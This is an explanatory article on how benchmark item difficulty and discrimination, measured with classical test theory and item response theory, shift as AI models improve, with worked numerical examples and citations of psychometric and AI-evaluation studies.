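# How benchmark difficulty and discriminative power change as AI models improve

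## What do "difficulty" and "discrimination" mean for a test question?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. The tasks may be multiple-choice physics questions, programming problems, or bugs to fix in real software. Each task comes with a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and governments and customers rely on them to judge how capable it is.

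An unchanged benchmark that looked hard one year can look easy two years later, and scores that were once far apart can bunch together. So it is unclear whether difficulty and the spread of scores are properties of the benchmark alone or of the benchmark in combination with particular models. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of tests of human abilities and traits, faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

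### From answers to scores

Psychometricians call a single question or task an item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing items, scoring each answer and combining the scores as separate decisions. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the evaluator uses every item, marks each answer 0 or 1 and takes the mean.

The score comes from a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table the response matrix. The textbook's matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. Its matrix for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are real issues from public software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each SWE-bench Verified row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software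 that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so any ability inferred from the row is partly due to the scaffold.

Adding up a row gives a model's total score, which many AI benchmarks report, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways to interpret this score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

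Each column contains the results for one item, and the idea of difficulty is based on those results. The models in the rows are the tested population.

### Facility and discrimination as statistics of a group

Classical test theory, the older way of describing test questions, dominated testing until the 1960s and is still widely used. It has two main statistics for each question.

Facility is the share of the tested population that answers an item correctly. If 30 of 40 models solve an item, its facility is 75%. Many texts call this number "item difficulty" and write it *p*. "Facility", the term used in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025), is clearer because a higher value means an easier item.

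The classical discrimination index is the correlation between success on an item and total score on the test. It runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that the models that solve the item are mostly those that do well overall, while a value near zero means that success on the item has little to do with success elsewhere. Analysts often leave the item out of the total so that it isn't partly correlated with itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this version to 567 items from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, using answers from 66 models. One item reached 0.84. Two others were near or below zero, and some models with strong overall scores did worse on them than weaker models. This may happen because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the item requires a different skill from the rest.

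Both numbers depend on the group taking the test as well as on the item. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, call this dependence the main limitation of classical test theory. Facility is higher when the group is more able. Discrimination tends to be higher in a mixed group than in a uniform one, because a correlation requires variation. If every model solves an item, or none does, the correlation is undefined. This happened with 22 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items in the same 2026 analysis. In a proof-of-concept pilot by a psychometrician who blogs as ramorel, the frontier models were all right or all wrong on nearly half the items. The pilot used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

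MMLU and MMLU-Pro show how much facility can mislead when different models take each test. MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, however, only 2 of the 567 MMLU items had a facility of 80% or more, compared with at least 373 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The models that took MMLU all date from before November 2023, while the 72 that took MMLU-Pro date from after June 2024. Anyone who overlooked this difference would conclude that MMLU-Pro was the easier test, and the paper warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

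The same error can occur within a single table of results. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, grows over time. The version that Stanford AIMS Lab describes has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because the older models attempted 713 or 880 problems and the newer ones attempted all of them. A recent problem's facility is therefore based only on recent models, which are mostly stronger, so the problem looks easier relative to an old one than it would if all 72 models had attempted both.

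Values also do not carry over from one kind of test-taker to another, so an item that separates stronger from weaker students may not separate stronger from weaker models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares the discrimination of reading-comprehension items among human learners with an index computed from language models' answers. Within a given level of language proficiency, the rank correlation between the two was 0.231.

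Facility does not necessarily change much when the list of models changes. In the MMLU-Pro analysis, researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models from a pool of 122 and recomputed both statistics each time. On average, the new facilities correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, and the new discrimination values at 0.97. Leaving out any one developer's models also made little difference. This is good evidence that items keep their order when the models are swapped for similar ones. It is weaker evidence about a stronger generation of models, because every sample came from the same pool and a correlation would stay at 1 even if every item became easier by the same amount.

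### The response curve

Another approach is to measure how the chance of solving an item changes as models get better, instead of averaging over whichever models are in the table. This can be done roughly without any theory. For the three MMLU items mentioned above, the researchers sorted the models into six equal groups by their score on the rest of the test and plotted each group's success rate. For the item with the 0.84 correlation, the success rate rises from the lowest-scoring group to the highest.

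Item response theory (IRT) replaces the six points with a smooth curve and the rest-of-test score with an ability, written θ, that a statistical procedure infers from all the answers together. By Hambleton and Jones's account, Frederic Lord set out the approach in the early 1950s, Birnbaum introduced logistic curves in reports of 1957 and 1958, and Georg Rasch published the simplest of them in 1960. The form that most AI work uses has two parameters for each item, hence its name, the two-parameter logistic or 2PL:

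P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model of ability θ solves the item. It rises with θ along an S-shaped curve, from close to 0 for very weak models to close to 1 for very strong ones. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is one half. Difficulty is on the same scale as the models' abilities, so an item can lie above or below a given model. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises, and the slope at θ = b is a/4. IRT discrimination and the classical discrimination index often move together, but a describes the curve, whereas the classical index is a correlation within a group.

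The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Under the 2PL, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), called the logit, equals a(θ − b), which is linear in θ. When a is 1, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Many older texts, including Hambleton and Jones's, also multiply a by a scaling constant D, so values of a from different sources may not be directly comparable.

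The formula depends on θ and b only through their difference, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions. Multiplying them all by a constant also changes no predictions if the slopes are divided by the same constant. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions, often chosen so that the tested models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, an ability of 0 means average ability among the tested models, not a lack of ability.

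P has a more concrete meaning for AI models than for people. A person can see a question for the first time only once, so a tester observes one answer and has to infer P. A language model that samples its answers at random and keeps no memory between attempts can answer the same question a hundred times, and the share of correct answers estimates P directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, treats this as an opportunity to test assumptions behind IRT that researchers have to take on trust when they test people.

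Rasch's version is the special case in which every item has the same slope, with a set to 1. Items then differ only in difficulty, and their curves are copies of one curve shifted left or right. If the Rasch form holds, and success on one item is independent of success on another given ability, the number of items a model solves contains all the information the data give about its ability, regardless of which items they are. Under the 2PL, the equivalent summary is the sum of the a values of the solved items. If two models each solve a different one of two items, the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate, while the 2PL ranks the one that solved the more discriminating item higher.

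Scoring models by plain accuracy thus implicitly assumes that all items discriminate equally. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the more the items' estimated discrimination varied within a benchmark, the more the ranking by accuracy differed from the ranking by estimated ability.

When items have unequal slopes, which one is harder can also depend on the model's ability. For example, one item might have a = 1.5 and b = 0, and another a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The second is more difficult as measured by b, but a model at ability −2 solves it about 22% of the time and the first only about 5% of the time. A model at ability 2 solves the first about 95% of the time and the second about 68%. The curves cross at an ability of −0.25, so the first item is harder for models below that point and the second is harder for models above it. Ranking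 the items by success rate would therefore give opposite orders for a group of weak models and a group of strong ones, even though neither curve had moved. This cannot happen under the Rasch form, where the curves are parallel.

Multiple-choice tests need one more parameter, because even a hopeless model will sometimes guess right. The three-parameter form, or 3PL, adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

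If a question has four equally tempting options, the guessing floor c would be about 0.25. A test-taker whose ability θ equals the difficulty b would then have a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between 25% and 100%. So b marks an even chance only if we ignore guessing.

### One item, three models

The table below describes an item with a = 1.5, b = 0 and no guessing. It gives the chance of success for models at three abilities, and the gap in success rate between two models whose abilities are half a unit apart, centred on each of those three values.

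| Ability (θ) | Chance of solving the item | Gap between two models half a unit apart | Item information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.7% | 3.4 points | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 18.5 points | 0.56 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.8 points | 0.02 |

The models in each pair differ in ability by the same amount. Around ability 0, where the curve is steep, their chances of solving the item differ by 18.5 percentage points. Around ability 3, the gap is close to zero because both models solve the item nearly every time.

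Item information, in the last column, measures how much an answer contributes to estimating a model's ability. For the 2PL it is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. Information therefore peaks at θ = b, with a value of a²/4, and falls on both sides. It adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. With a hundred items like this one, the standard error would be about 0.13 for a model at ability 0 and about 0.64 for a model at ability 3, which is larger than the half-unit gap in the table.

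On a real benchmark, the most informative items change as the model improves. Hofmann and colleagues fitted 2PL curves to the items in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They then kept the items and curves fixed and simulated a model whose ability rose steadily through training. Very easy items were the most informative at the start, and very difficult ones at the end.

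The classical statistics shift in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator gives the example item to a large population with equal numbers of models at abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its facility is 50%, and success on it correlates with ability (standing in here for total score) at 0.69. If the whole population moves up by three units with the same spread, the facility rises to 95% and the correlation falls to 0.27. In a population with equal numbers at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the facility is 50% again, but the correlation is only 0.29 because the models are so similar in ability. The item's curve, with a = 1.5 and b = 0, is the same in all three cases.

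The classical index can rise or fall as the population gets stronger, depending on whether the group moves towards the steep part of the item's response curve or away from it. Hambleton and Jones draw one response curve over two groups of test-takers, and in their example the item is both easier and more discriminating for the stronger group. A low index is therefore ambiguous, because the item may be faulty, or it may be sound but much too easy or too hard for the models in the table. Among the MMLU-Pro items that fewer than a fifth of models solved (leaving aside those that none did), the mean index was 0.06, against 0.59 for items with a facility between 60% and 80%. We cannot tell from these figures alone how many of the hardest items are faulty and how many are sound but too hard.

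Whole benchmarks show the same contrast in how far they separate models, though less cleanly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three models on two tests. On the mathematics problems in MATH 500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%, a range of 3.9 points. On a task of writing formal logic proofs, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%, a range of 59 points. Part of the contrast must come from the tests requiring different skills, since Gemini and DeepSeek also swap ranks. But scores around 90% leave little room for models to differ, which researchers call saturation.

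An item's facility and observed separation can therefore change a great deal while its response curve stays the same. Hambleton and Jones explain that the curve can be steadier because the chance of success at a given ability does not depend on how many test-takers have that ability. If the curve is the same whichever population takes the test, the item has a difficulty of its own once the scale's zero and unit are chosen. Psychometricians call this property invariance, and the arithmetic above assumed it. Hambleton and Jones add that invariance holds only when the statistical model fits the data, and whether it fits the answers of successive AI models is an empirical question.

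## Does item response theory make a question's difficulty independent of who is tested?

In theory, item response theory makes a question's difficulty independent of who is tested, but real tests only partly meet the conditions this requires. Suppose a single 2PL curve, with one value of a and one of b, gives every model's chance of success on an item. Two analysts calibrate the item by estimating a and b from the answers of different populations of models. Apart from estimation error, they will recover the same curve. Their values of a and b can still differ because each analyst chooses a zero and a unit for the ability scale, but one linear change of scale will convert the first analyst's values into the second's for every item in the test.

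### One curve, two sets of numbers

Let m be the ability on the first scale that the second analyst labels zero, and let s be the size of the second analyst's unit, measured in units of the first. The conversion is then:

θ′ = (θ − m) / s

b′ = (b − m) / s

a′ = s × a

The product a′(θ′ − b′) equals a(θ − b), so each model's chance of success on each item stays the same. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) give the same transformation in slightly different notation in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They use two constraints to fix the scale's zero and unit, because the models' answers don't determine either.

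For example, an item might have discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 2.5 on a scale set by older models, whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Newer models' abilities average 2 on that scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An analyst who has only the newer models' answers sets the mean of those models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so m is 2 and s is 0.5. On the new scale, the item's difficulty is (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1.0, and its discrimination is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

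| Model | Ability, old scale | Ability, new scale | a(θ − b) on either scale | Chance of solving the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average older model | 0 | −4 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Average newer model | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Strong newer model | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Anyone who compared the two calibrations without converting them would conclude that the item had become easier and had lost half its discrimination, although its curve has not changed. A third analyst who used Rasch's form, kept a at 1 and set only the newer models' mean to 0 would give the same item a difficulty of 0.5.

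To find m and s, the analysts need something that links the two calibrations, such as items that both populations attempted. In principle one shared item is enough. Its discrimination fell from 1 to 0.5, which gives s, and its two difficulties then give m. Every other shared item tests invariance. If invariance holds, an item with a = 2 and b = 1.5 on the old scale must have a = 1 and b = −1 on the new one. If it had b = 0 instead, no choice of zero and unit could reconcile the two calibrations. At least one of the items would show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that older and newer models of equal ability had different chances of solving it.

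### Rasch's argument for separating items from people

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch built a theory of measurement around this property. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) required that a comparison between two items should not depend on which people answered them or which other items were in the test. Likewise, a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered or who else took part. Weighing works this way, because any sound balance will show which of two stones is heavier, whatever else is weighed. Rasch thought that a test score counted as a measurement only if it behaved in the same way, and he treated the requirement as a general principle of science.

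Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". In *On Specific Objectivity*, he explained that "objectivity" had carried many meanings since the ancient Greeks, and that he added "specific" to restrict it. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, describes the property as holding within a well-defined frame of reference, so it applies only to a stated class of items and a stated class of test-takers.

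Rasch's own model meets the requirement because ability cancels out when two items are compared. The odds that an AI model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b are exp(θ − b), so the ratio of its odds on two items depends only on the difference between their difficulties.

The cancellation also works with counts of right and wrong answers. Suppose two items have difficulties of 0 and 1.1. Among 1,000 models of ability 0, about 375 will solve only the easier item and about 125 only the harder one. Among 1,000 models of ability 3, the numbers are about 124 and 41. The ratio is 3 to 1 in both groups, and its natural logarithm is the difference in difficulty, 1.1. An analyst can therefore compare the two items without estimating any model's ability. The gap in facility, however, depends on the models' ability. It is 25 percentage points in the weaker group (50% and 25%) and only 8 points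 in the stronger one (95% and 87%).

Under the 2PL, θ cancels only if the two items have the same slope. Otherwise their curves cross, and which item is harder depends on which AI model is being tested. Followers of Rasch think this disqualifies the 2PL. *Child development with the D-score* lists Engelhard's requirements for invariant measurement, which include item curves that never cross. It includes Rasch's model among those that support such measurement, but not the 2PL. Stemler and Naples argue that once curves can cross, the scale need not mean the same thing for all test-takers. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* goes further and calls such IRT estimates "by definition heavily sample and item dependent".

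If the 2PL is true, its a and b are as fixed as Rasch's b, up to the choice of zero and unit, so that last criticism is too strong. But the 2PL has no single order of difficulty that holds for everyone. On any one item, the difference in logits between two AI models is a times the difference in their abilities, so the ratio of two such differences depends on neither a nor b. A comparison such as "model A is twice as far ahead of B as B is of C" therefore does not depend on the item, even when slopes differ, and Tutz cites a 1995 proposal by Irtel for comparing three test-takers at once in a model with slopes. Tutz also shows that any family of rising curves, logistic or not, separates items from people in the same way if the curves share one shape and differ only by a shift left or right.

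### What has to be true

Sources differ on when a question's difficulty is independent of who is tested. *The Effects of Mixture Distribution of Calibration Sample* (2014) limits the claim to samples of test-takers from the same population, and requires that a single ability account for their performance. Successive generations of AI models are not obviously samples from one population, so extending the claim to them needs evidence.

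The requirement of a single ability is probably the hardest to meet. For example, if every model tested reads Finnish perfectly, the difficulty of a physics question written in Finnish depends only on the physics. But if some models read Finnish poorly, two models that are equally good at physics can have different chances of solving it, and calibrating the question on physics ability will give it a different difficulty.

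The formula also has to match the true shape of the curve. Suppose an item really follows the three-parameter form, with a = 1, b = 0 and a guessing floor of 0.25, and an analyst fits a 2PL curve, which has no floor. A 2PL curve that matches the item's height and steepness has a discrimination of 0.35 if matched at ability −2 and 0.97 if matched at ability 2. A weak population and a strong one would therefore give the analyst very different parameters for the same item. If other items in the test have no guessing floor, rescaling ability will not make the two sets of estimates agree.

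Item response theory requires that, among models of equal ability, answers to different questions be independent of one another. *Psychometric evaluation of the Danish language version*, which validates a questionnaire for student teachers, lists this among the standard requirements, along with a single trait, curves that rise with ability, and no differential item functioning (DIF). Two questions about the same passage can violate independence, because a model that misreads the passage may fail both. The shared failure is then counted as information about ability, which usually makes the estimated slopes of both items too steep. The size of this error depends on how often the tested models misread the passage.

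Finally, the ability ranges of the two populations should overlap. Without overlap, the two groups could still share the same curve, but nobody could check, because each group's answers show only the part of the curve within its own ability range. If every newer model solves an item, their answers put no lower limit on its difficulty.

Researchers sometimes rely on invariance to get past this limit. *Differential utility of teacher and parent–teacher combined information*, a study of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had a sample with high levels of the traits in question. It acknowledges that such a sample shows only the upper tail of each item's curve, but says the parameters should be roughly those the general population would give, because they are "a property of the items themselves". This reasoning is valid if the lower part of the curve also has the assumed shape, but a sample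 confined to the upper tail provides little evidence about that.

### True parameters and estimated ones

Even if all the conditions hold, only the true parameters are invariant. Estimates of them come from a finite set of answers, and their accuracy depends on who gave those answers. Rupp's thesis *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models* describes the idea that IRT guarantees invariance as a myth that is not uncommon among researchers. It also finds that when invariance fails, the practical effect is minor under many conditions.

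In the example of the two Rasch items, the ratio was 3 to 1 at both abilities, but only models that solve exactly one of the two items contribute to it. There were 500 such models at ability 0 and 165 at ability 3, so the stronger group yields the same ratio on average, but from about a third as many models.

Tutz measured this effect in a simulation that generated answers from the Rasch model for six items with difficulties between −1.5 and 1.5. The difficulties were then estimated with a method whose equations contain no ability parameters. With 100 test-takers of widely varying ability, the estimates were off by 0.231 on average. With 100 test-takers drawn almost entirely from the top of the scale, the average error was 0.311, and with 200 of them it fell to 0.213. Tutz therefore calls it a misinterpretation to say that such estimates do not depend on the choice of people.

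Two calibrations will therefore never agree perfectly, even under perfect invariance. *ROAR-CAT*, a study of an online reading test, compared item difficulties from its main calibration with those from three school samples and found correlations of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.93. Some of the shortfall from 1 is sampling error. The gap between two items could still be very steady. The made-up word "hust" was 3.55 to 3.81 units harder than "ggnoi" in every sample, although the samples differed in age, income and language background. This is the kind of stability Rasch had in mind. Sampling error tends to be larger with AI models, because there are far fewer models than schoolchildren to test.

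### What tests on people have shown

In studies of human test-takers, IRT showed a smaller advantage over classical statistics than the theory might suggest, partly because of how researchers measured that advantage.

The best-known negative result is from Fan, who in 1998 analysed a large educational data set with both classical test theory and IRT, and found no evidence that IRT's item parameters were more invariant than the classical ones. *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (Progar and Sočan, 2008) reports that Fan's classical and IRT ability estimates always correlated above 0.96, and the two measures of item difficulty above 0.90. These correlations show that the methods agree about the same people, but they are little evidence of whether either method gives stable results when the people change.

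*A Psychometric Replication of Fan (1998)* reached the opposite conclusion with another large sample. It found that classical difficulties were not invariant between high-ability and low-ability groups, while difficulties from Rasch's model were highly invariant. Like Rupp, it criticized judging invariance by the size of a correlation, and it recommended checking a scatter plot for a straight-line relationship.

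A calculation with five Rasch items, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, shows why. A group at ability 0 solves them 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of the time, and a group at ability 2 solves them 98%, 95%, 88%, 73% and 50% of the time. The stronger group's success rates are 10 to 46 points higher and are spaced differently, even though the two sets of rates correlate at 0.94, which looks like near-invariance. The two easiest items are 15 points apart for the weaker group and 3 points apart for the stronger one. Rasch difficulties would differ between the groups only by a constant shift of 2.

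Progar and Sočan used data from the 1995 Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS). Nearly 4,000 third- and fourth-grade pupils from six European countries answered 39 mathematics items, and a similar number answered 37 science items. Progar and Sočan estimated both kinds of statistics separately for each grade, sex and country and compared the results across groups. Their IRT model, the 2PL, fitted the mathematics items fairly well but the science items poorly. About half of the science items departed significantly from their predicted curves, compared with 30% of the mathematics items, and the science test clearly measured more than one thing.

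| Agreement between groups | Mathematics, classical | Mathematics, IRT | Science, classical | Science, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, across grades | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Difficulty, across countries | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.859 | 0.835 |
| Discrimination, across grades | 0.894 | 0.930 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Discrimination, across countries | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.601 | 0.514 |

Progar and Sočan conclude that IRT parameters are generally more invariant than classical statistics if the model fits and less invariant if it does not. The science columns support the second claim. Support for the first comes mainly from discrimination, since in mathematics the two methods' difficulty figures are within 0.01 of each other. These figures are correlations, so they don't show the shift in level between grades. Upper-grade pupils found the mathematics items easier, as expected, and there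 is no standard way to correct facility for this. Progar and Sočan report that once they put the IRT difficulties on a common scale, the two grades' values were almost the same in absolute terms as well.

Both methods also gave less stable results across countries than across grades, though the comparison is rough because agreement was measured slightly differently for countries. The comparison suggests that differences in what groups have been taught can change a question's measured difficulty more than differences in ability can, and no statistical model of a single ability will remove that effect.

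A good part of IRT's advantage in comparing difficulties may come from replacing percentages with positions on a scale, which classical test theory can also do. *Relationships Among Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory Frameworks* (2015) points out that earlier simulations had used IRT models both to generate the data and to analyse them, which could favour IRT. Its own small simulation compared IRT with a version of classical theory that assumes a normally distributed variable behind each right or wrong answer. On this assumption, a facility of 84% becomes a threshold one standard deviation below the group's mean. The two approaches gave quite comparable results, and neither had an advantage. This result does not justify comparing raw facilities between groups, because the classical method had already converted them to thresholds. If the items have equal slopes and ability is normally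 distributed, the thresholds in one group are a linear function of those in another, as is also true of b.

### The disagreement among AI evaluators

Both views have carried over into AI evaluation. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) credits IRT with "disentangling latent responder ability from item properties". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the parameters "strongly depend on the employed population of systems and benchmarks". They propose using written rubrics to rate what each item demands, without reference to how other models performed.

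The first view is right that IRT gives ability and difficulty separate parameters. A stronger group can therefore raise the share of correct answers on an item from 8% to 38% without any change in the item's curve, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from the item being easier.

Zhou and colleagues are right about the published numbers. Recalibrating on new models, with their mean ability set to 0 and standard deviation to 1, can change all the difficulties, discriminations and abilities. In the worked example, the average older model's ability drops from 0 to −4 even though its answers stay the same. This dependence is harmless if m and s can be recovered. Without shared items or models, a difficulty of 1.0 means only that the item lies one standard deviation above the average ability of the models tested.

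Their objection is stronger if a benchmark tests several abilities. In their tests of three families of language models, scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for quantitative and logical reasoning rose in models that work through a chain of thought before answering. Suppose one analyst calibrates a mixed benchmark on models that differ mainly in size, and another uses models that differ mainly in how much they reason. The first analyst's θ will mostly reflect knowledge, and the second's will mostly reflect reasoning. An obscure but simple factual question could then be hard on the first scale and do little to separate models on the second, and no linear conversion between the scales would remove that discrepancy.

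The testing procedure is also part of the frame of reference. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, from two public leaderboards that run it differently, and found systematic shifts in ability between the two procedures. They therefore define ability as performance within a given benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and note that using common item parameters for different groups of models assumes invariance.

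An evaluator can keep the scale fixed by reusing the old values of a and b to place each new model on it, but this doesn't show that the items still behave as they used to. If a few items have become easier relative to the rest, comparing items can reveal the change. But if every item has become half a unit easier for newer models, perhaps because their training data contained similar questions, the answers will look exactly as they would if those models were half a unit more able. IRT uses only the difference between θ and b, so an evaluator cannot distinguish these two cases from right and wrong answers alone.

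## How reliably can difficulty be estimated from the models that exist?

With results from about a thousand AI models, an analyst can estimate the difficulty of most items precisely. Many benchmarks have results from only a few dozen models, in which case the ranking of the models tends to be more trustworthy than the estimated discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) of any one item. If no model solves an item, the results show only that it is too hard for the models tested, and any exact figure for its difficulty comes mostly from the analyst's assumptions.

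### Calibration with few models and many items

The most direct way to calibrate a benchmark is joint maximum likelihood, which means choosing the abilities and item curves that make the observed answers most probable. Takayama and Shimizu use an algorithm of this kind that updates the abilities with the item curves fixed, then the curves with the abilities fixed, and repeats until the values settle. They may settle on a solution that isn't the best one, because the formula multiplies two unknowns, the slope and the ability.

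*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) avoids joint maximum likelihood because each additional model adds another unknown ability to estimate, so errors in the item estimates may not vanish as the sample grows. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this problem by assuming a distribution of abilities, usually normal, and averaging over it while estimating the items.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that data from human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI data have far fewer test-takers and many more items. This imbalance hurts the item estimates most. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in difficulty therefore takes four times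 as many models, however many questions the benchmark has. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can make its answers less noisy, but it does not add a test-taker.

Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 open-weight models include only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights), which come from 50 combinations of model family and size. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software issues, and 39 of them used the same scaffold.

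Models' abilities can also fall into clusters. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight strong models and added four weak ones so that easy items would distinguish between at least some of the models. If all the strong models solve an item and all the weak ones fail it, its difficulty could lie anywhere in the gap between the two groups.

### Items that every model solves, or none does

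Suppose 30 models, all of ability 0, fail an item. Under the Rasch model, the chance of this is 58% if the item's difficulty is 4, 93% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 8. A higher difficulty always makes the result more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Likewise, if every model solves the item, the estimate is minus infinity.

To get a finite number, an analyst can add a prior, which is an assumption about how difficulties are distributed before anyone looks at the answers. The table gives the estimated difficulty of an item for the same 30 models, first without a prior and then with two normal priors centred on 0. (With a prior, the estimate is the most probable value given both the prior and the answers.)

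| Models that solve the item | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 30 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 2 of 30 | 2.64 | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| 1 of 30 | 3.37 | 2.14 | 2.81 |
| 0 of 30 | infinite | 2.43 | 3.50 |

The prior hardly affects the estimated difficulty of middling items, but it changes the estimate for the unsolved item by more than one unit. That estimate also depends on the number of models. If 300 models of ability 0 had failed the item instead of 30, the narrower prior would give a difficulty of 4.24. Even without a prior, a single model's answer can move an estimate near the bottom of the table from 2.64 to 3.37, whereas in the middle of the range one answer moves it by about 0.13.

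Such items are common in benchmarks that people still consider hard. In SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 tasks went unresolved in all 166 of Bulut's runs. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions that its creators filtered to be too hard for the models of the time. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found 85 questions that none of their 29 models solved among its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions.

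Sharma and colleagues dropped the 85 questions, and Bulut fitted the 2PL only to the 473 tasks that some but not all runs resolved. For the main analysis, though, Bulut kept all 500 tasks and treated their difficulties as draws from a normal distribution, which acts as a prior. Dropping unsolved items avoids difficulty estimates that the data cannot support, but it also removes the questions most likely to help test stronger models later.

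Estimates of discrimination can also grow without limit. If the ten strongest of 30 models solve an item and the other twenty fail it, a steeper curve always fits the answers better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that such clean splits are more likely in a small sample. Sharma and colleagues encountered them often. Between 14% and 26% of their items had an estimated discrimination above 5, depending on the software's random starting values, and they capped these estimates at 5.

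### How far a few dozen models can be trusted

The broadest test of these methods is a simulation study by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check how well an estimator recovered them. They compared four estimators across 18,000 conditions:

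- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values from the range that the data and the priors allow
- variational inference, a faster method that replaces this range with a simpler approximation
- a neural network of the kind that Zhou, Huang and colleagues proposed

The classical estimators could be too slow or computationally demanding for large benchmarks. The estimators that were practical at that size could give unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. AI benchmarks often combine all three conditions, so an evaluator may have no estimator that is both practical and reliable.

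Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues for the finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and followed their advice to test the method on simulated data resembling the real data. But with 27 or 54 runs per simulated leaderboard, estimated task difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96, and estimated run abilities at 0.99. The simulated difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, so a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits.

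The more favourable result is probably due largely to Bulut's use of the Rasch model, which has only one number to estimate per task. The simulated answers also followed that model exactly. On the real SWE-bench Verified data, the 2PL model fitted better than the Rasch model, but their ability estimates correlated at 0.995, so the choice of model hardly affected the ranking of the runs.

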